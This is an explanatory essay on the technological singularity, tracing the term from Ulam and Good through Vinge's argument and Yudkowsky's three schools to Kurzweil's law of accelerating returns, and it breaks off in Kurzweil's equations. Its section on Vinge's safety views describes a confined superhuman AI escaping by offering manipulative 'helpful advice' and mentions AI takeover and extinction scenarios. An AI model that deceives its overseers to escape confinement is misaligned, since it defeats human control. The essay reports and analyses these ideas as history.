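# The technological singularity: Vinge's argument, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and the charge of magical thinking

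## Where the word "singularity" came from and what it has meant

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology, especially machine intelligence, advances so far that human life changes beyond recognition. Two writers did most to spread the idea. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, used the word for the moment when minds greater than ours begin to drive events and our models of the future stop working. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, used it for the result of exponential technological progress, which he predicted would arrive in 2045 and bring abundance and very long lives. Critics have dismissed the idea as religion or magic. The dispute is hard to follow partly because its participants use the word for several things, and partly because it had exact meanings in mathematics and physics before anyone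 applied it to history.

### The mathematical and the physical sense

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite answer. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. It has no value at x = 0, because division by zero is undefined, but it has a value for every other number.

Physicists use the word where the equations of a theory break down in this way. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that the matter inside a black hole falls to the centre and ends up in a volume of zero, where its density would be infinite. Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory no longer holds there. A black hole also has an event horizon, a surface around the centre from inside which no light or other signal gets out. The equations still work at the horizon, but an outside observer cannot see past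 it. Writers on technology have borrowed both ideas, the failure of the theory and the limit on what an observer can see, often without saying which they mean.

Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on how its doubling time changes. In exponential growth the doubling time is constant. A quantity that doubles every ten years is 1,024 times as large after a century and about a million times as large after two, but it never reaches infinity. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time in years, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, approaches 20 but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

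| Years elapsed | Exponential: doubling time fixed at 10 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic figures follow the formula 20/(20 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. At t = 20 the formula divides by zero, so the curve has a singularity in the strict sense, at a specific date. The exponential figures follow 2^(t/10), which is finite for every t, so an exponential curve has no singularity, nor any other special point. On a chart covering any century of ten-year doublings, the last decade accounts for half of the total rise, so the curve always seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge.

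Much writing on the subject ignores the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, wrote of an "exponential runaway", although a quantity that grows exponentially is still finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth does reach infinity at a particular date, but no real quantity will follow the formula that far, because matter and energy run short first or the process changes. A hyperbolic fit therefore implies only that the trend must break before that date, which is a weaker and odder conclusion than infinite progress.

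Infinity is also different from unpredictability. The hyperbolic formula's value at 19.9 years is easy to calculate (it is 200). The result of a close election is hard to predict, although nothing in it grows. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry takes the usual step from infinity to unpredictability in a couple of sentences, going from a graph that veers off towards infinity to a technology that accelerates "off the map" into unpredictable regions. That step needs an argument, and different authors have given different ones.

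### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

This use of the word goes back to *John von Neumann*, a memoir that Ulam (1958) wrote for the American Mathematical Society after his friend's death in February 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who created game theory and did early work on the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not go on.

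Later authors have relied heavily on this remembered remark, but Ulam's one sentence is the only evidence for it. He did not say when the conversation took place or why human affairs could not continue, and his wording does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. When he sent a first draft to Robert Oppenheimer, who then ran the institute in Princeton where von Neumann had worked, Ulam (1957) warned that it was "written in haste" and still uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes.

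Ulam and von Neumann were both mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. It means a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. For example, e^(1/x) grows without bound as x approaches zero from above, but falls to zero as x approaches from below. Read literally, the phrase would describe a history that becomes erratic rather than infinitely fast. Ulam may have meant nothing so exact. But on the next page he described von Neumann's way of forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. A function cannot be continued in this way to an essential singularity. The two images are therefore consistent, since von Neumann forecast events by extending history forward and saw a point ahead that the extension would not reach. Ulam's verdict on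 the method was mixed, because most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War proved right, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not come.

Another line of thought started from machines rather than from technology at large. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control eventually. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) places the next step in 1959, when the British mathematician Irving John Good described a mechanism for the change, though he had not yet named it.

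Good (1965) supplied one six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that greatly outdoes even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

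Good's short argument has an obvious weakness. He argues that a machine can design a better machine, but does not address how much better it would be, how long the work would take, or whether the next improvement would be harder than the last. He also does not use the word "singularity", and the image behind his argument is a chain reaction, not a point where a formula fails. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* still credits him with the concept, with some justification. Vinge built his whole case on a thought in Good's abstract, where Good remarked that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines and added, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

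In a 2001 interview with *Locus* magazine, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge said he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him there that if anyone ever achieved a human-equivalent intelligence, it would very soon make things very different, and the outcome would be in some sense unknowable because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. In January 1983 he put the idea into a column for *Omni*, a popular science magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the dictionary's editors have found no earlier example of the word in this sense.

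Vinge wrote in the column that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own. History would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, and we would be unable to understand what came after. He presented this partly as a problem for science-fiction writers like himself, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. Anyone who set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

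Vinge took his image from physics a little carelessly, since the horizon of a black hole, not the singularity at its centre, prevents an observer from seeing inside. Ten years later he gave a reason closer to physicists' usage. He told the NASA symposium that the event deserved the name because it is a point "where our models must be discarded". No quantity goes to infinity in either version.

Vinge distinguished his meaning from von Neumann's. He read Ulam's sentence as showing that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect. For Vinge, superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. In the *Locus* interview he granted that the two ideas overlap, since both end in a situation that people cannot know in advance. But von Neumann attributed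 that situation to the advance of technology itself, while Vinge attributed it to technology producing something smarter than a human being. A century of rapid invention by ordinary human engineers could therefore satisfy Ulam's description without counting as a singularity for Vinge.

Other writers soon moved away from Vinge's meaning. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story in *Analog* by Marc Stiegler, who credited the idea to Vinge but explained it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us, with no mention of superhuman minds. In 1997 the Australian writer Damien Broderick spoke of an unprecedented upheaval around 2050, or maybe 2030. By 2011 a writer in the *New Yorker* treated the Singularity as Kurzweil's term for the moment when artificial intelligence equals or surpasses humankind.

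### Three schools and their quarrel

By then Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, had lost patience with what he called "Singularity paste". In a September 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded, he sorted the discussion into three schools and gave each a core claim and a stronger one. He listed himself among the advocates of one school, so he was not neutral.

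He called Kurzweil's school accelerating change, and included the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which means people are wrong when they intuitively expect about as much change in the coming decades as they have already lived through. Its strong claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

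The event horizon school is Vinge's, and in Yudkowsky's view it holds the original meaning of "singularity". Humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and their brains have produced all social and technical progress. The school's core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the present and be far stranger than a world with better gadgets. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent, just as knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing at its level.

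Yudkowsky placed himself, with Good, in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with computers wired to their brains would probably use their greater intelligence to design the next generation of brain-computer interfaces. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like the chain reaction in a mass of uranium that has gone critical. At an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in total before the process dies out, while at 1.1 each round is larger than the last. Above the threshold of one, progress would speed up from the pace of human neurons to that of transistors, and would surge to minds vastly more powerful than ours before physical limits stopped it.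 Yudkowsky did not insist that this growth would follow a smooth exponential.

The three core claims are compatible. If advances in technology speed up further advances, tools that improve the mind should come sooner than intuition suggests. If those tools then improve the minds that build the next tools, that is another reason to distrust the recent past as a guide, and a reason to expect a future different in kind.

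The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose that machines surpass us in 2039 and a forecaster extends the law to 2099. Sixty years allow thirty doublings, so chips at the end of the century would hold about a billion times as many transistors. This forecast assumes that a person today can tell what superhuman designers will achieve decades after they take over, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. It also assumes that those designers will keep doubling the number every two years, as human engineers did, which contradicts the strong claim of an explosion. The event-horizon and explosion claims also contradict each other, although the essay does not spell this out. If the aftermath is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict that it will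 be a rapid climb to the limits of physics.

A writer can draw on all three schools without contradiction by using them in turn, as Vinge did in 1993. He relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware to expect superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, quoted Good on the runaway growth in intelligence, and stopped extrapolating at the point where the new minds appear. The contradiction arises when someone extends the hardware trend past that point.

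Yudkowsky was less patient with definitions that had no argument behind them. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the time when development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. An S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit, certainly has such a moment. Yudkowsky told Machine Intelligence Research Institute readers that he found it uninteresting because nothing follows from it.

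In a 1998 comment on Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three things that the word "singularity" might refer to, whereas Yudkowsky later distinguished lines of argument. Verticality means that technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence means that someone creates minds well beyond the human level. Unpredictability means that we can know next to nothing about what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to hold all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If only the first two came true, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom thought this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past each other.

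In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that "we are now in the singularity", while describing the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. That description fits what Yudkowsky calls accelerating change. An exponential has no singular point, and Vinge's singularity would have begun only if minds beyond the best human ones had started to drive events.

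## Vinge's argument that superhuman intelligence ends prediction

Vinge encountered the limits of prediction while writing novels, before he argued for them as a mathematician. In the NASA paper he suggested that science-fiction writers had felt these limits first, because the "hard" writers among them try to tell specific stories about everything technology may do for us. They had once set such stories millions of years ahead. But the more carefully they extrapolated, the sooner they reached something they could not describe, which he called an "opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to beings beyond humanity, and he complained that by 1993 even interplanetary ones did.

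Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of his essay with notes he added in 2003, wrote that science fiction writers had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them away from the plot. His own novel *A Deepness in the Sky* uses one of these tricks by taking place thousands of years after progress in hardware and software has stopped. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventures had post-human or transhuman characters in the background.

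A novelist's difficulty is weak evidence about forecasting, because a novel needs characters whose motives a reader can follow, and a forecast can be useful with much less. In the NASA paper, Vinge therefore needed an argument that did not depend on the requirements of fiction.

### The argument in four steps

Vinge did not set the paper out as a proof, but his reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

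1. Technology will soon create minds more intelligent than any human mind.
2. Those minds will drive progress, and will do so much faster than people did, partly by creating still more intelligent minds.
3. People cannot model, from their own level, what such minds will do.
4. Therefore our models of the future fail at the point where those minds take over.

Vinge supported the first premise with four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The number of routes made Vinge more confident that one of them would work.

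The strength of that inference depends on how independent the routes are. If each had a 30% chance of success and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If all four depended entirely on the same thing, it would stay at 30%. Vinge's routes lie somewhere in between. He wrote in 1993 that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware, and added in his 2003 notes that the fourth does too, indirectly.

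Vinge thought that "intelligence amplification", his name for improving people with networks and interfaces, was very likely a much easier route to superhuman minds than the AI projects most people imagine. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on what we have should take less work than figuring out what we are and constructing it from nothing. He claimed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. Some of the research he proposed was modest, such as chess tournaments open to mixed teams of people and computers. He also thought that even a brain link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus. He thought the internet was advancing fastest of all these projects and might bring on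 the singularity before anything else.

The first premise also assumes a step from machines as clever as people to machines that are cleverer. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived in Elon University's database of predictions, Vinge called this "only a small leap" without explaining how anyone would make it. The simplest way is to run a human-level machine mind on a faster computer so that it thinks faster, though speed alone may not be enough to support his conclusion.

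Vinge drew on evolution to support the second premise. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which works through creatures surviving or dying. People can instead simulate changes in their heads and reject the bad ones, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far removed from our past as we are from the lower animals. Developments once expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably come within a century.

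The comparison explains how thinking can be faster than trial and error, but it does not give a rate. A simulation is only as good as the knowledge that goes into it, so a superhuman mind that lacked some fact about the world would have to run an experiment to find it, as people do. In a later essay for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Gizmodo excerpted, Vinge gave a second reason to expect a sudden change. He pointed to the Slammer worm, malicious software that had spread across the internet within minutes. The worm shows how fast a program could take over existing machines, but not how fast it could make progress, because a worm only copies itself.

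### Weak and strong superhumanity

The claim about prediction rests on the third premise, which depends on what kind of superhuman mind appears. Vinge distinguished two kinds. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs faster. He asked his readers to picture themselves as prisoners in their own homes, with jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. A prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape while the jailers experienced little more than five minutes.

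A strongly superhuman mind differs from ours in kind. Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, so he used a dog as an example. He asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give a dog even one human idea if its mind were sped up enormously. He plainly expected the answer to be no. The dog would only have more of the thoughts that dogs have, and there may likewise be insights that people would never reach, however long they had.

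Only the strong kind supports the third premise. A weakly superhuman inventor would reason as people do, so a person with enough time could follow every step. It would still surprise us, since at a million times our speed it could do four centuries of work in an afternoon. Predicting its inventions would be about as hard as predicting human technology four centuries from now, which is very hard but in a familiar way. With a strongly superhuman mind, more time would help the forecaster no more than it helps the dog.

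Vinge applied the distinction to uploads, human minds copied into computers, in a September 1998 message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to the Extropians' mailing list. He wrote that uploads which merely ran faster would look superhuman from outside but would not become much greater within themselves. Even if immortal, they would stay within the limits of the original blueprint.

Faster hardware makes a human-level mind only weakly superhuman, but Vinge's conclusion requires a strongly superhuman one. He hinted at a solution when he remarked that a dog's mind might give a different result if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. Fast minds of human quality could try to rewire themselves or their successors, with centuries of working time for each attempt. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and the AI route to unpredictability depends on it. The biological and human-computer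 routes might change the wiring directly, but Vinge did not show that they could change it enough.

Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what happens after the singularity, most often the rise of humankind among the animals. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a public talk in San Francisco, wrote that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. The strength of his claim varied over the years. In the *Wired* interview he called things past that point "completely unknowable", while Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, said only that they are "intrinsically less knowable" than before.

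Vinge still speculated about what would follow the singularity. In the NASA paper, he wrote that the best guesses would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. He expected such minds to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand. Our ideas of good and evil assume separate, stable minds with narrow channels between them, so he thought they would not fit the new era. He did not claim much authority for these guesses. At the USENIX conference, he used the words "A tadpole speculates on wetlands management" to introduce his thoughts on software after the singularity.

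### No promise of a good outcome

The four steps do not imply that the future will be good for people. Vinge had set aside mere abundance as a "glut of technical riches". He thought the new era could be "pretty bad", with human extinction one possibility and perhaps not the worst. He expected a world of superhuman minds to still have plenty of work for minds of about human ability, as components of machines or of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be much like us, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. Vinge thought these creatures might be the closest thing left to human beings, and compared their position to that of animals under human rule.

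Vinge did not expect anyone to prevent the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the research only ensures that someone else gets there first. He believed progress would continue even if every government understood and deeply feared the threat. His argument assumes that no agreement could hold among all the parties able to do the work.

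Vinge rejected two existing proposals for keeping superhuman machines safe. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued for one of them, which was to confine the machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge replied with his story of the prisoner, in which a fast mind, over years of its own time, could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. This reply assumes only weak superhumanity, which makes it harder to dismiss, but it also assumes that the machine wants to get out.

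The other proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous models. He offered no evidence for the size of that handicap. If it were small, buyers might well accept it for safety.

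Vinge thought people could have some influence at the start, since small things trigger even the largest avalanche. How much depends on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from human-level to superhuman minds. In his 2003 notes he described a hard takeoff as lasting a few hundred hours and a soft takeoff as lasting decades, perhaps more than a century. People could plan for a soft takeoff and learn from it as it happened, but a hard one would leave almost no time to act. He thought the most nightmarish form of hard takeoff would be a race between two countries, each with a secret project. By 2005 he was recommending intelligence amplification, partly because it might let human researchers keep up with events.

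Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that amplification also had dangers. It could create "a rather sinister elite", and people have evolved over millions of years a competitiveness that a mind built from scratch might lack. In September 2005 he proposed to reduce the danger by encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and by sharing the benefits as widely as possible.

Vinge's best case was also strange. He wrote that if people could become their own successors, they might live as long as they could make the universe last. But a mind that never grew would resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that grew might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He doubted that whoever enjoyed such a long life would still be the same person in the sense that we care about.

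He later grew somewhat more hopeful about survival. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted the 2007 talk, reported that Vinge doubted AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup that can work without massive connectivity. When the host asked how long machines would be clever enough to kill us but not yet wise enough to keep us, Vinge answered, "About four hours".

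### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that results would come within thirty years, and Vinge wanted to avoid the same evasion. He based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades.

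Predicting a date from the trend requires knowing how much hardware a mind needs. Vinge reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation disagreed on this by a factor of ten million. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than researchers generally believed, so the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first minority's view puts parity about 20 years away, at around 2012, and the second's about 66 years away, at around 2058.

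Hardware also sets only the earliest plausible date. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not say how long this delay would be, and the hardware trend alone cannot justify ending the window in 2030. Twelve years later, Vinge advised an audience of programmers not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and to prepare for several credible scenarios instead.

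He also listed signs that should appear as the event approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. Radical ideas would spread faster. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, whereas by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. The event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, who would protest that they had been "tweaking some parameters".

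These symptoms are hard to use as a test because he attached no numbers to them. In the NASA text he wrote that "we are seeing" the old predictions of true technological unemployment come true. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly different version of the paper, Vinge (1993) used the future tense. If the symptom was already present in 1993, it is little help in judging how near the event is.

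### How it could fail to happen

From the start, Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. In the NASA paper he cited arguments by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against thinking machines. He wrote that if either was right, or if neurons were more powerful than generally believed, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up". They would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

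Ten years later he decided that he had left out the best objection. Vinge wrote in his notes that even with enough raw power, people might never learn to organise the parts into something that behaves in a superhuman way. He summed this up in a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the maximum effectiveness of software grows in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware goes from 1,000 times its original power to a million times, the logarithm goes from 3 to 6, so the maximum effectiveness only doubles. If hardware power doubled every two years, this maximum would rise by a fixed amount every two years, so it would grow linearly while hardware grew exponentially. Vinge gave no derivation for the law, but it shows how the hardware trend could continue without runaway growth in intelligence.

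Vinge had already ranked this kind of failure high. In the 1998 message he listed the scenarios he would bet on, from most to least probable, while calling such a bet "really foolish". His first was a very hard takeoff from a vast number of small, networked devices spread through the environment. He would later describe hard takeoffs as almost impossible to plan for. His second was no singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea that humanity and its technology together form a single compound creature. Vinge therefore thought failure more likely than success through amplification, even though he had called that route much easier than AI. He gave no probabilities, so the list does not show how close second place was to first.

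Vinge made the no-singularity case most fully in his 2007 talk in San Francisco. He called the period after the disappointment the "Age of Failed Dreams" and joked that by 2040 elderly nerds would wander around their old people's homes asking where the singularity was. In his scenario, ever larger software projects fail in ever more spectacular ways, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Buyers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can put them to proper use. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends, perhaps with no physical barrier in sight. Research on materials then stagnates, partly because it lacks new generations of computers.

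He then described three long futures that might follow. In "A Return to MADness", the great powers return to nuclear confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" destroys civilisation. In "The Golden Age", the population falls peacefully, living standards rise everywhere, and people who stay young into great old age take a personal interest in the distant future. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries alternate, and archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" recover the lost technology. Vinge feared that the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than the Golden Age, and saw self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as the best hope for long-term survival.

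The talk also covered what his argument means for planning. Long-range planning is close to useless, almost by definition, if the singularity comes, but plans that reach beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal if it does not. A sensible planner therefore plans mainly for futures without a singularity, however likely the singularity is.

Vinge still called the singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. He was ranking it above other futures that avoid disaster, but he did not say that it was more likely than disaster, or more likely than not. The Long Now Foundation's account of the talk omits "non-catastrophic". Two years earlier, Vinge had said that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" and that it could itself be a catastrophe.

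In July 2010, Vinge told a conference on applied AI that he still stood by the dates he had given in 1993. Vinge (2010) thought people might have learned something about the approach to the singularity, but nothing more about what the world would be like after it. He now compared the singularity to the Cambrian explosion as well as to the rise of humans. In the Cambrian explosion, about half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared over some millions of years. The rise of humans had produced one new kind of mind, but he now thought many kinds might appear within decades, unless the first to arrive blocked the rest.

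Vinge died in March 2024, almost seven years before the end of his predicted window, which is still open in October 2026. He was waiting for minds that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". More automation of skilled work, or more surprises for AI researchers, would fit his list of symptoms but would not show that such minds exist.

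## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) depends on trend extrapolation, which Vinge warned programmers against in the same year. Kurzweil came to the subject as an inventor, and recalled realising in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, even when the engineers can make them work. He began to track how fast processors, memory and communications improved, so that he could design products around parts that did not exist yet. During the 1990s he developed a theory of why these technologies improve so steadily, and called it the law of accelerating returns.

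### Why evolution speeds up

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) applied the law to every evolutionary process and counted technology as one. An evolutionary process uses the methods it developed at one stage to create the next, so the next stage comes sooner. DNA gave living things a record of successful designs to build on. Once animals had settled body plans, organs such as the brain could evolve quickly. The first computer designers drew circuits on paper, while later ones used computers to work out much of the detail. Kurzweil concluded that the "returns" of such a process, meaning its speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power, grow exponentially.

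Kurzweil added a second feedback loop. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases. He calls this double exponential growth.

Better tools make the next tools easier to build, but this does not imply a constant doubling time. If each generation of tools makes designers 10% faster and the next design takes 10% more work, the pace stays the same. Kurzweil's argument requires tools to improve faster than problems get harder, and he relies on historical data to show that they have.

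In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), a short statement for the website Edge, Kurzweil wrote that the "order" of information increases over time. A version of that statement in *celebrating* (2020), a selection of his essays, defines order as information that fits a purpose. For living things the purpose is survival, and for a program that trades shares it is making money. Adding data does not necessarily increase order, but uniting two theories in a simpler one can. Kurzweil gives no unit for order, so nobody can check directly whether it grows exponentially. His evidence comes from quantities he can count, above all price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys.

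Critics often object that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does when rabbits reach a new habitat and eat the available food. Kurzweil answered that an evolutionary process draws on two relatively unbounded resources. One is its own growing order, which supplies better tools. The other is the "chaos" of its surroundings, such as mutations or changing markets, which supplies new options. He accepted that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but calculated that this limit would not constrain growth until after the twenty-first century.

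### S-curves and the five paradigms

Kurzweil also accepts that no single technology grows exponentially for ever. He uses "paradigm" to mean one approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve and levels off as it nears its limit.

The law depends on a new paradigm taking over as the old one levels off. As the old approach stalls, the pressure to find another rises and research money moves to the alternatives, one of which is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still hold a vacuum. By around 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and they replaced tubes in computers. The new paradigm then began its own S-curve, and Kurzweil describes the long exponential as a cascade of such curves.

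He counted five paradigms in computing:

1. electromechanical calculators, as in the United States census of 1890
2. machines built from relays, which are switches moved by electromagnets
3. vacuum tubes, as in the computer with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
4. separate transistors, as in the machines for the first space launches
5. integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

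Moore's law describes only the fifth of Kurzweil's computing paradigms. He therefore expected computing power to keep growing after Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen no later than 2019. He thought the sixth paradigm would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 "famous" calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

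Kurzweil's best answer to anyone who thinks he merely extended Moore's law is that the trend began long before anyone made a chip and continued through four changes of technology. But the trend holds only if each new paradigm arrives before the last one stalls and has at least as much room to improve. Pressure and research money lead engineers to look for a successor, but they give no reason to expect that one exists.

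### Six epochs

The Singularity Is Near extends the same pattern to the whole history of the universe. Kurzweil divides that history into six epochs, and in each of them information takes a new form:

| Epoch | Where the information is | What the epoch produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | Molecules complex enough for life |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Organisms with nervous systems |
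| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | A species that can model the world and make tools |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines combined | Intelligence that is mostly non-biological |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy at large | Intelligence spreading out from Earth |

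Kurzweil calls the mechanism "indirection", because evolution creates a capability and then uses it to produce the next. DNA produced brains, which now produce technology, and each step is faster than the last. By his figures, the most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while machines' computing power was doubling about every year. He expects the singularity to begin with the fifth epoch, and in the sixth he expects intelligence to spread at up to the speed of light, or faster if that limit can be bypassed.

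Kurzweil's argument for acceleration supports only part of his scheme as a theory of history. It assumes a process that keeps records of what worked and builds on them. Life and engineering fit this description, but the formation of atoms after the Big Bang does not. The last two epochs in the table have not happened, so they are forecasts.

To show that the acceleration is continuous, Kurzweil plotted major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web on logarithmic axes, with the time before the present on one and the time to the next event on the other. The points lie close to a straight line. Anticipating the objection that he had picked convenient events, he repeated the exercise with fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He also cited the physicist Theodore Modis, who had merged such lists into 28 clusters and found the same progression.

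The line, however, shows the pattern of hyperbolic growth, not exponential growth. Near both ends of the chart, the gap between one event and the next is about half the time from the first event to the present: two billion years out of roughly four billion, and fourteen years out of roughly thirty.

### The equations

Kurzweil put the law into mathematical form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book. He used three quantities: V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He began with two assumptions:

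- V = c₁W, so computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = c₂V, so knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power.

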